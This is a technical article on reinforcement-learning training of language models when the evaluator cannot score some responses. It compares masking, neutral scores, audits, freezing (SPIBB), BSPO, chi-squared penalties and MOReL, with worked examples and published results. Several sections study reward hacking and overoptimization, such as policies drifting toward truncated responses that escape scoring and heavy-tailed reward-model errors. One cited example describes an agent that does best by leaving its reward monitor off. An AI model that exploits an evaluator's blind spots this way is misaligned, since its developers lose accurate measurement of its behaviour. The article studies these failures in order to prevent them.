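Masking leaves unscored responses out of the update, so they don't need a score. In an RLOO group, this has almost the same effect as giving them the mean score of the other responses. If three responses score 2, 3 and 4 and a fourth, D, is unscored, masking D gives the others advantages of −1.5, 0 and +1.5. Giving D a 3 makes those advantages −1.33, 0 and +1.33, and D's advantage is 0. In GRPO, filling in the mean also reduces the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages of the scored responses. If only two of eight responses have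 scores, their advantages double.

The baseline matters more than this choice of scale. Suppose a checker gives correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and a group of 16 answers has five correct, five wrong and six that the checker can't score. If the code averages only the ten scored answers, the baseline is 0.5 and their advantages sum to zero. If the code counts the other six as zeros in the baseline and then masks them, the baseline falls to 0.31. The scored answers then have a positive average advantage, so training raises their total probability and lowers that of the masked ones.

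Even with the right baseline, masking is neutral only in a special case, which is tiny natural gradient steps on a policy with one adjustable number per response. The natural gradient measures step size by how much the probabilities change. For this policy, each step multiplies every probability by exp(ηA), where η is the step size, then rescales them to sum to one. A masked response has A = 0, so only the rescaling can change its probability, and that effect vanishes in the limit of tiny steps because the scored advantages average to zero. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, one step with η = 1 reduces the masked response's probability from 20% to 18.1%, while ten steps with η = 0.1 leave it at about 19.8%.

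An ordinary gradient step behaves differently. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for each response's adjustable number as π(y) · A(y), so common responses move more than rare ones. Suppose a good response starts at 20%, a bad one at 60% and a masked one at 20%. The masked response's number never changes, and the good response's number rises exactly as fast as the bad one's falls. But the masked response's probability depends on all three numbers. It rises to 22.4% when the good and bad responses are equally likely, returns to 20% when the good one reaches 60% and the bad one 20%, and falls to 5.4% by the time the good one is a hundred times as likely as the bad one. Masking therefore raises the probability of unscored responses while good scored ones are rare and lowers it later.

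These are average effects, and individual updates are noisier. In the update that *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives for a single sampled response, the numbers of all the other responses move in the opposite direction to the sampled one's. These movements cancel only on average. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that they can matter in a simulation with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. Starting from equal probabilities, every run with one baseline settled on the best action, while some runs with another settled on a worse one.

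A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so any update to a scored response also changes the probabilities of similar unscored ones. If a masked proof begins with the same 50 tokens as a scored proof with a positive advantage, training makes that opening more likely. When the baseline is computed over scored responses only, the masked update follows the gradient of E[r | scored], the average score among the responses that the evaluator scores. This objective doesn't account for how many responses get a score. Masking therefore favors a parameter change that makes the scored answers better on average, even if it also makes the evaluator abstain on many more responses, so training can push the policy toward abstentions.

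A KL penalty can add its own bias. GRPO usually applies the penalty to every response as a separate term. If the code masks only the score and not the KL term, the unscored response in the three-response example ends at 25.8%, the same as when it gets the current policy's raw average.

### Masking in practice

Most of the evidence about masking comes from mathematics training with an automatic checker. Developers cap the length of responses, and a response that reaches the cap has no final answer to check. Many training set-ups count these truncated responses as wrong. The abstention here is caused by length rather than unfamiliarity, but developers must still choose what score, if any, to give the response.

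*DAPO* (2025) made masking popular under the name "overlong filtering". It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems with integer answers, with a cap of about 20,000 tokens. Masking truncated responses instead of penalising them raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 36%. *DAPO* argues that the penalty punished sound reasoning just for being long. Its final recipe still penalises length to some extent, through a gradual penalty for responses approaching the cap. Adding this penalty coincided with a further rise from 38% to 41%.

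*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested the choice of baseline directly. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of 8,000 tokens, using groups of 16 responses, and compared three treatments:

| Treatment of truncated responses | Share truncated | Accuracy of complete responses | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of zero, no masking | Fell | Fell sharply early on | Rose |
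| Masked, but counted as zeros in the baseline | Between the other two | Fell sharply early on | Rose |
| Masked and left out of the baseline | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

The last row is what one would expect from optimizing E[r | scored]. Overall accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. If the share that finishes drops from 60% to 40% while accuracy among finished responses rises from 50% to 60%, overall accuracy falls from 30% to 24%, even though the masked objective has improved. The report calls this result a form of reward hacking. All three policies did equally well when given 32,000 tokens, and the unmasked one used fewer tokens, so the final recipe dropped masking.

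*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that the effect of masking truncated responses depends on the cap on response length. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four stages and compared masking with a negative reward in each. Masking helped noticeably at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were initially truncated. It helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did worse at 32,000. The table gives accuracy after the last stage for two limits on response length during testing.

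| Test | Masked, 32,000 tokens | Penalised, 32,000 tokens | Masked, 64,000 tokens | Penalised, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The differences on mathematics are small. Repeated tests of one model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 could be due to chance. But the penalised model did better in all eight comparisons.

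Other results also suggest that masking helps mainly under a tight length cap. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found substantial benefits with a cap of 8,000 tokens. With higher caps, the mask mostly removed responses the model could learn little from, and in instruction-tuned models a growing share of truncated responses were endless repetition. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on an arithmetic puzzle. Masking produced the longest responses of any method tested, probably because nothing discouraged long responses.

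*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a more recent system, masks a wider range of outcomes. It trains a model to turn business problems into code for an optimization solver, then runs the code. A correct result scores 1 and a wrong number scores 0. Code that fails outright scores −0.1 or −0.15, depending on the fault. The system masks responses it can't score fairly, such as truncated responses and programs that run for more than 120 seconds or are too large for the available solvers. It computes the baseline from the remaining responses.

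On 93 hard problems with eight attempts each, the model got 25.5% of attempts right after training with plain 0 and 1 scores, 34.4% with the graded penalties, and 35.9% with masking. The increase from 34.4% to 35.9% is 11 more correct attempts out of 744. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 49.5% to 51.6% with masking, which is two more problems out of 93. Both gains are weak evidence that masking helps.

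Truncation became less common in this system, although it uses the same kind of baseline as the Skywork experiment. When training switched to long-form reasoning, 28% of validation responses failed to finish their reasoning. After 160 updates, that share had fallen to 7%. The small KL penalty may have helped, or finishing may have been easy to learn from the scored responses. Masking with a scored-only baseline therefore doesn't always drive a policy toward unscored responses.

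*SLAI T-Rex-V2* also shows what can happen when the advantages of scored responses don't sum to zero. In one variant, whenever every response in a group failed, the baseline was 0.1 instead of the group mean, which made all the advantages negative. Lowering the probability of every sampled response raises the probability of responses that weren't sampled. By the end of training, the variant's responses were 2.3 times as long as with the normal baseline, their entropy (a measure of randomness) had tripled, and accuracy was lower.

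Outcomes known to be bad need different treatment. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a version of GRPO for responses in an invalid format. Suppose a group has four invalid responses scored −1, three valid but wrong ones scored 0 and one correct one scored 1. The mean is −0.375, so using it as the baseline would reinforce the wrong answers. The method instead averages only the valid responses, which gives a baseline of 0.25, and penalizes invalid ones separately. It also smooths the baseline by adding a few imaginary results. With one success and one failure added, a group whose only valid response is correct has a baseline of 2/3 instead of 1, so that response still gets some reinforcement. The same smoothing would help when an evaluator abstains on all but one response in a group.

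### Down-weighting as partial masking

A developer can multiply a doubtful response's advantage by a weight between 0 and 1 instead of masking the response completely. The baseline has to use the same weights, or the weighted advantages won't sum to zero. With a weighted baseline, down-weighting has the same side effects as masking. Down-weighting also delays an error more than it prevents one. Without a KL penalty, a bad response with a weight of 0.1 gets as much reinforcement in a thousand updates as one with full weight gets in a hundred.

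*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calls its version of this idea UARM. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would receive. The median serves as the score. The model also outputs the shortest interval between quantiles that is wide enough, according to held-out ratings, to contain the true rating 90% of the time. UARM then converts the interval's width into a weight for response i:

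noise_i = (width_i/1.645)², signal = max(0, group variance − average noise), weight_i = signal/(signal + noise_i).

The code adds a tiny constant to the signal to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is weight_i · (r_i − group mean)/√signal. For a Gaussian, a 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so this formula makes the noise variance four times too large.

The paper illustrates the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one an advantage of +1.66. UARM is meant to fix this by giving the padded answer a wide interval, which reduces its weight to near zero.

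The weight suppresses the padded answer but doesn't help the good one, because UARM keeps the unweighted group mean of 9. The good answer is still one point below that mean, so its advantage stays negative and can become more so. Suppose the other three intervals are negligibly narrow and the padded answer's is wide enough to give it a weight of 0.1. The signal variance then falls from about 44 to 13.5, and the advantages become −0.27 for the good answer and +0.30 for the padded one. Using the weighted mean of 5.8 as the baseline would put the good answer 2.2 points above it. Widening the padded answer's interval further doesn't solve the problem, because once its noise variance exceeds four times the group variance, the signal variance drops to zero and the whole group stops contributing.

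UARM's experiments don't test any of this, because they involve no policy training. They measure how well the reward model predicts ratings on the half of the test data where it is most confident. UARM did best on all three datasets. On UltraFeedback, for example, it explained 79.4% of the variance, against 77.0% for the best alternative. According to its abstract, UARM also reduces reward hacking, but these experiments don't show that, and the paper leaves broader tests of it to future work. The intervals look useful, but a developer should combine them with a weighted baseline.

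### Auditing the unscored responses

A neutral score is a sensible default when nobody knows how good the unscored responses are, but those responses still have a quality that people can measure. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) formalizes this distinction between a reward and its observation for agents that can't always see their rewards. In one of its examples, an agent can press a button to turn on a monitor that shows its rewards, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. The best policy is to leave the monitor off and collect a reward it never sees, because unseen rewards still count. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends this work to rewards that may never be observable and defines a worst-case standard for them. For a language model, a developer can usually pay a person to judge unscored responses, and so can estimate their average quality instead of assuming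 the worst.

The developer draws a random sample of unscored responses, has people judge them, and gives every unscored response the average score. This is the best single score for them. Because they all get the same score, the policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy does, and training can only change their total probability. Each extra unit of probability adds their average true quality to the objective. The exponential average in the neutral value doesn't apply here, because training can't shift probability toward the better unscored responses.

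In the three-response example, suppose the third response stands for many unscored ones, and an audit finds that their average quality is 0.3. Their total probability should then fall from 20% to 9.8%. Staying neutral, by leaving the total at 20%, would lower the objective (average quality minus the KL penalty) by only 0.02. If their average quality were −2, staying neutral would lower the objective by 0.43. If the average were 0.9, the total should rise to 26.5%.

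The audit has to use the evaluator's scale. If the evaluator is a checker that marks answers 1 or 0, people can mark the sampled answers the same way. If they mark 60 of 200 answers correct, the average is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.03. A preference-trained reward model is harder to audit because its scores are offset by a different constant for each prompt. People can instead compare an unscored response with scored ones for the same prompt. If they prefer the unscored response in 30% of comparisons with a response that scored 1, the Bradley–Terry model puts it 0.85 points lower, at 0.15. The developer can average these gaps over many prompts and apply the average relative to each prompt's own scores.

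A single average can also hide large differences in quality. Suppose half of the unscored responses are original proofs with a quality of 1 and half are gibberish with a quality of −1. Their average is zero, and giving them all that score would cut each kind's share from 10% to 2.8%. Auditing the two kinds separately and scoring each by its own average would raise the proofs to 18% and cut the gibberish to 0.3%. Separate averages are worth the effort if people can easily sort the sample into kinds that an automatic rule can also recognise.

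The developer should replace the neutral value with an audited average when the two differ by clearly more than the average's sampling error. With a neutral value of 0.717, the average of 0.30 from 200 labels easily meets this test, while an average of 0.65 from 20 labels doesn't. Precision matters more when β is small, because an error of 0.1 in the score multiplies the odds of an unscored response by 1.2 when β = 0.5 but by 2.7 when β = 0.1. The average also describes only the responses the policy was writing during the audit. If it is above the neutral value, training will increase the share of unscored responses, and the new ones may be worse than those that people judged, so the developer should repeat the audit as that share grows.

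Sometimes the developer can judge a response's quality from the reason for the abstention, without an audit. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, many truncated answers might have been correct with more room, so counting them as wrong is unfair. When the cap in training matches the limit in use, a truncated answer is a failure, and zero is its correct score on a checker's scale. This would explain why *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found that masking helped at 8,000 tokens but not at 32,000, and why the penalised model's lead on mathematics shrank when the test allowed 64,000. When a response is unscored because it is unfamiliar, the developer can tell little about its quality from that reason, and so needs either the neutral value or an audit.

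## Keeping the original behaviour where scores cannot be trusted

Giving unscored responses the neutral value holds their probability steady. A developer can also achieve this directly by requiring the policy to keep its original probabilities wherever the scores are unreliable and optimizing only the rest.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, developed this idea for offline reinforcement learning. They start with a record of what an existing policy did in each state and what rewards followed, and they want a new policy that is very unlikely to be worse. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

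1. Count how often each action appears in each state of the record.
2. Freeze every state-action pair that appears fewer than N_min times.
3. Build a model of the environment from the record, and use it to estimate the long-run value of each action under the current policy.
4. In each state, give every frozen action its old probability, and give all the remaining probability to the unfrozen action with the highest estimated value.
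5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with four actions. The last column shows a variant that lets the probability of a frozen action fall but not rise.

| Action | Estimated value | Old probability | Frozen | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | No | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | No | 70% | 80% |
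| 4 | 4 | 20% | Yes | 20% | 20% |

An ordinary algorithm would always choose action 4 because its estimate is high, even though that estimate is based on little data. SPIBB ignores the estimates for actions 1 and 4 when it sets their probabilities. The variant lowers the probability of action 1 because its estimate is low, but it does not raise the probability of action 4.

SPIBB's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance falls short of the old one's by at most

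ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N_min) · log(2 · S · A · 2^S/δ)) − (estimated improvement).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, V the largest possible total reward, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The bound depends on N_min, which the developer chooses, not on the rarest action in the record. It assumes the old policy generated the record.

The theorem's bound is very loose. One of the experiments uses a grid of 25 squares with four moves and γ = 0.95. With δ = 5% and N_min = 20, the first term of ζ is about 128, although the total reward is at most 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every unfrozen pair. The theorem explains why the method should be safe, but the evidence that it works with realistic amounts of data comes from the experiments.

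On the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets and measured the average performance of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary offline learning improved on the old policy on average, but it sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets. This happened because one or two lucky observations made a rare action look good. SPIBB matched or beat the old policy except when the datasets were smallest and N_min was low. A competing method, which subtracts a penalty for rarely seen actions, did as well as SPIBB on average when the penalty's weight was 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal.

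They also tested a neural-network version on a simulated helicopter, where exact counts are useless because no state occurs twice. Each recorded use of the same action in a state at distance d < 1 added 1 − d to the count, so what was frozen depended on the distance measure. An ordinary deep-learning method did much worse than the old policy. SPIBB beat the old policy on average for any N_min of 1 or more, and in the worst tenth of runs for 8 or more.

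The variant loses the guarantee, because an unlucky estimate can eliminate a good action. It was still safer than SPIBB in most experiments. Laroche and colleagues point out that a sensible old policy tends to choose better-than-average actions, so the actions it rarely chooses are usually bad. When a random policy generated the data, the variant did slightly worse than SPIBB.

The later *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces SPIBB's strict split between frozen and free actions with a gradual one, and reports better safety and average performance. SPIBB also needs the old policy's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for cases where the developer must estimate them, but a developer training a language model can compute the reference policy's probability for any text.

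### Freezing responses to a single prompt

For a single prompt, freezing the unscored responses gives exactly the same policy as the neutral value. Let p be their total reference probability. Frozen responses have π = π_ref, so they add nothing to the KL penalty, and the scored responses share the remaining 1 − p in proportion to π_ref · exp(r/β). Each scored response therefore gets

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / M,

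where M is the average of exp(r/β) over the scored responses. If the unscored responses instead get the neutral value β · log M, the normalising sum is Z = (1 − p)M + pM = M, which leads to the same formula. In the earlier three-response example, both methods give 70.5%, 9.5% and 20%.

The equivalence breaks down without a KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the neutral value approaches the highest score on the prompt. At zero, moving probability between the highest-scoring response and the unscored ones doesn't change the objective, so the unscored share can drift. A constraint still keeps that share fixed, so it also suits reasoning training without a KL term.

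The variant that only lets probabilities fall needs the score the reward model would have given if it had not abstained. The table shows the unscored response's final probability for two such scores, with β = 0.5.

| Withheld score | Trust the score | Freeze | Allow only a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 20% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 20% | 20% |

This protects against overrated responses. But if the withheld scores are mostly noise, it also lowers the total probability of unscored responses, because some lose probability and none gain any.

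Training can't hold a response's probability exactly fixed, because all responses share the model's parameters. A developer could approximate this constraint by penalising (log(π/π_ref))² only on unscored responses. Freezing the probabilities of individual tokens is easier, but the probability of the whole response can still change. Suppose an opening has a probability of 10%, and the reference policy follows it with an unfamiliar token 20% of the time, so the two together make up 2% of responses. If training raises the opening to 50% while the token stays frozen at 20%, their share rises to 10%.

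### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also separates behaviour the data cover from behaviour they don't, but it treats the uncovered part very differently. Its method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), works on tokens. The reward model keeps the language model's next-token output alongside the score, and its training loss includes a small term for predicting the next token in the preference data, which barely affects its accuracy at ranking responses. A token is "supported" if the reward model gives it a probability above 1 in 10,000 at that point in the text, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

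To test this definition, Dai and colleagues collected responses from throughout a training run and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a larger "gold" model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, which is close to its accuracy on ordinary test data, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, which is not far above chance. The definition therefore picks out responses that the reward model judges badly.

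It is still a crude test for abstention. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, a 500-token response has a 39% chance of containing at least one unsupported token, so long responses fail more often. An otherwise ordinary answer could also fail because it contains an unusual surname, and an invented fact could pass if it is written in common words.

BSPO trains PPO's critic to predict −15, a stand-in for the lowest possible value, immediately after an unsupported token. If the critic predicted 2 just before the token, a one-step calculation gives the token an advantage of −17. This pushes the policy away from unsupported responses, and in theory the final policy never produces them. If the unscored response in the three-response example got a score of −15, its probability would fall from 20% to less than one in 100 trillion. A neutral version would have the critic repeat its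 earlier prediction of 2, which would give a one-step advantage of zero.

The push against the unsupported token can be much weaker than the drop to −15 alone would produce, because PPO usually also adds later changes in the critic's prediction, each multiplied by a factor such as 0.95 for every further token. If the prediction returns to 2 after the next ordinary token, the unsupported token's advantage is −17 + 0.95 × 17 = −0.85.

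Dai and colleagues describe BSPO as penalising unsupported tokens without affecting supported ones, but their own theorems show that this holds only once the policy has stopped producing unsupported tokens. Before then, suppose a supported opening usually leads to a score of 2, but 10% of the time the policy follows it with an unsupported token, valued at −15. The opening's value is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−15) = 0.3, so training discourages it too. They also prove that the policy improves steadily until it is the supported policy that the reward model rates highest, but this does not rule out exploits made of supported tokens.

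Dai and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to relabel 30,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on them. The policy was Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO with plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that caps the reward model's score, and two ways of using an ensemble of four reward models. Most of these alternatives overoptimized. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising at all three sizes and ended highest, and the number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low instead of climbing sharply. This is good evidence that pushing the policy away from unfamiliar text prevents overoptimization. The comparison didn't include a method that treats unfamiliar text neutrally, so the push may not have been necessary.

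### What the KL penalty does not know

The standard KL penalty restrains departures from the reference policy equally, whether or not the evaluator can score them reliably. In the earlier example of noisy scores, a score of 2 implied an expected quality of 1.6 for a familiar response and 0.4 for an unfamiliar one. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of both by 55 relative to a response that scores 0. Based on expected quality, the factors should be 25 for the familiar response and 2.2 for the unfamiliar one. No single β gives both the right factor, because their scores are the same. Raising β to 2.5 corrects the unfamiliar response's factor to 2.2 but also cuts the familiar one's to 2.2.

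Dai and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty and found that the gold score rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. BSPO kept improving at larger KL distances. They argue that this is because the region where the reward model is accurate isn't a ball around the starting policy, so a penalty on distance blocks some safe moves and allows some unsafe ones.

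Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail much more severely. They treat a score as true quality plus an error and ask how often the reference policy's responses get extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. If the scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

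The construction raises the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold t to 10/t, which adds at least ten points to the average score. The table compares a heavy tail, where a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
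|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the policy behaves as before 99.99% of the time, gets extremely high scores on the rest, and incurs almost no penalty. Its true quality barely changes if quality is light-tailed. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit.

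Current reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13.4. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error. They also acknowledge that training might not find the low-KL policies in their proof. A bounded score, such as a probability of correctness, rules out the heavy-tail problem.

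Overoptimization happens anyway, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because error and quality aren't independent. In one of their examples, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A response that scores above 6 is then almost always a mediocre one with a large error, since about 1 in 800 responses is of that kind and only 1 in a billion is good enough to score that high without error. However high the threshold, the average quality of the responses that score above it stays below 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1.) This happens even though both tails are light, so concentrating the errors on one group of responses is enough to stop progress. If unfamiliar responses are that group, an evaluator that abstains on them removes the large errors from the objective,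 and freezing then keeps the policy from shifting toward those responses.

### A stronger penalty on large departures

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes penalizing the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. KL averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence in effect averages the ratio π/π_ref itself. If this average ratio is C and the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most ε√C. KL gives no comparable bound. For example, if training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but C is about 101, so an error of 0.1 on the reference policy's responses could become an average error of 1.0 on the new policy's.

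Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties. If scores span a range R, the KL penalty alone lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), while the combined penalty limits that factor to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

One of their examples shows the difference. Response A has a reference probability of 50% and a true quality of 0.5. Responses B and C have probabilities of 0.5% each, and D has the remaining 49% and a quality of 0. Either B has a quality of 1 and C of 0, or the reverse. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in any of them, and the data then can't settle which is better. Suppose B is the good one, but the fitted reward model favors C. With β = 0.1, the policies are:

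| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 40.1% | 59.6% | 0.20 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 93.4% | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| KL penalty, with B and C frozen | 98.4% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The KL penalty leaves the policy worse than the reference. Increasing β to about 0.2 would raise the policy's quality to 0.42, still below the quality reached with the combined penalty. Freezing does best, as long as the evaluator flags B and C as unfamiliar. But this is the unlucky case. If the reward model had happened to favour B, the KL policy's quality would have been 0.80, so its average over the two equally likely cases is also 0.50. Caution therefore improves the worst case here but not the average.

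Huang and colleagues also prove that their method, χPO, competes with any policy whose responses the comparisons cover well, even if the comparisons cover other policies poorly. Like direct preference optimization (DPO), χPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, but it replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They tested both methods by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline.

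| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the top row, the difference is well within the margin of error. χPO tolerates weak regularisation and long training much better, partly because the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO. It still lost 8 points by the fourth pass at β = 0.05.

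The chi-squared penalty also uses a proxy for the evaluator's reliability, namely how rare a response is under the reference policy. This makes sense in the theory of Huang and colleagues because the reference policy generated the responses being compared. If other models generated them, the penalty, like InfoRM's distance, can discourage responses that the evaluator judges accurately.

### The cost of freezing

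A frozen region keeps the reference policy's faults, and these limit overall quality more as training improves the other responses. Suppose the evaluator abstains on 10% of responses, and half of those are bad, as are 30% of the scored responses, so that 32% of all responses are bad. If training cuts the bad share of scored responses to 2%, the total falls to 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of the remaining bad responses are frozen ones.

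Keeping the original behaviour hurts performance most when the original policy is poor. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on random environments with an old policy whose performance was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal. On small datasets, ordinary offline learning beat SPIBB in both safety and average performance, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB caught up as more data allowed it to change more actions. Keeping the original behaviour therefore suits a language model that already writes well better than one at the start of its training.

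Freezing also preserves good behaviour that nobody has recognised yet. In the four-response example, B is the best answer, and it keeps its 0.5% share. The policy will write it about once in 200 attempts, so people can find it, label it and let training reinforce it. BSPO would tend to eliminate such a response before anyone judged it. Laroche and colleagues similarly note that their own variant may be the wrong choice when a developer collects data in several rounds and needs to keep trying the uncertain actions. But freezing can't make a rare response common enough to study. If the reference policy writes a new kind of proof once in a million attempts, the frozen policy will too, and people will probably never see one to label.

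## Conservative methods from offline reinforcement learning

SPIBB keeps the old probability of rarely recorded actions. Many other methods in offline reinforcement learning treat such actions as worse than their recorded results, so the policy moves away from them. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this conservatism to the field's usual task, in which no later trial can correct the mistakes of a policy learned from the record.

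### Why maximising favours the least tested actions

Suppose a dataset contains 100 trials of action A and one trial of action B. A's true average reward is 0.5 and B's is 0, and each trial adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The recorded averages have standard errors of 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Neither estimate is biased, but a policy that picks the action with the higher estimate picks B 31% of the time. When it does, B's estimate averages 1.13, although its true average is 0. With 20 actions like B, each tried once, the policy picks one of them 99.9% of the time.

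*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this link between the error in an action's estimated value and the action's chance of being chosen a "spurious correlation". Noise in a reward model's scores likewise puts too many unfamiliar responses among the highest-scoring ones.

This gets worse in problems with many steps. The usual methods estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. If taking the maximum inflates the next state's value by 0.1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the inflation builds up to 9.9. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries the overrated action, gets a poor reward and lowers the estimate, but an agent learning from a fixed record can't try the action and so can't correct the estimate this way.

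A lower confidence bound reduces the problem by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each estimate. With a multiple of two, it subtracts 0.2 from A's estimate and 2 from B's. The table shows how often each rule picks B and how much less reward it earns, on average, than always choosing the better action.

| True average of B | Highest estimate picks B | Average loss | Highest lower bound picks B | Average loss |
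|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.15 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.45 |

Choosing by the lower bound nearly eliminates the loss when B is bad, but it means rejecting B nine times in ten when B is good. If the two cases are equally likely, choosing by the plain estimate does better on average. The case for caution is much stronger with 20 untested actions that are all worth 0. The plain estimate then leads to a loss of 0.5 almost every time, while the lower bound leads to a bad action only about 20% of the time.

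### Halting at unknown actions

The closest precedent for an abstaining evaluator is MOReL, which Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MOReL*. It works as follows:

1. Use the record to learn a model of the environment that predicts the next state.
2. Build a detector that labels a state-action pair "known" if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be close to the truth, and "unknown" otherwise.
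3. Add a halting state that the policy can never leave. Every unknown pair leads straight to it, and every step there earns −κ.
4. Train the policy inside this modified model.

Nobody can check the guarantee in step 2 directly. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version trains an ensemble of models and labels a pair unknown when any two members disagree by more than a threshold.

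If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, halting subtracts 99 points from the total, which can't fall below −100. MOReL ignores the model's predictions of what follows an unknown action, much as an abstaining evaluator withholds its score, but the policy then learns to avoid the action as if it were known to be terrible. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be accurate for some of the flagged state-action pairs, because the detector flags every pair for which it can't guarantee the model's accuracy.

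In return, the policy's performance in the modified model is a lower bound on its real performance, apart from small errors. With unlimited data, the trained policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

(2R/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^T],

where R is the largest possible reward and T is the step at which the optimal policy first meets an unknown pair. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.3 if T is 500 and 181 if T is 10. Total rewards span only 200 points, so the guarantee is almost empty when the best policy leaves the record early. A response to a prompt counts as a single step, so if the best response is unknown, the bound is the whole range of rewards.

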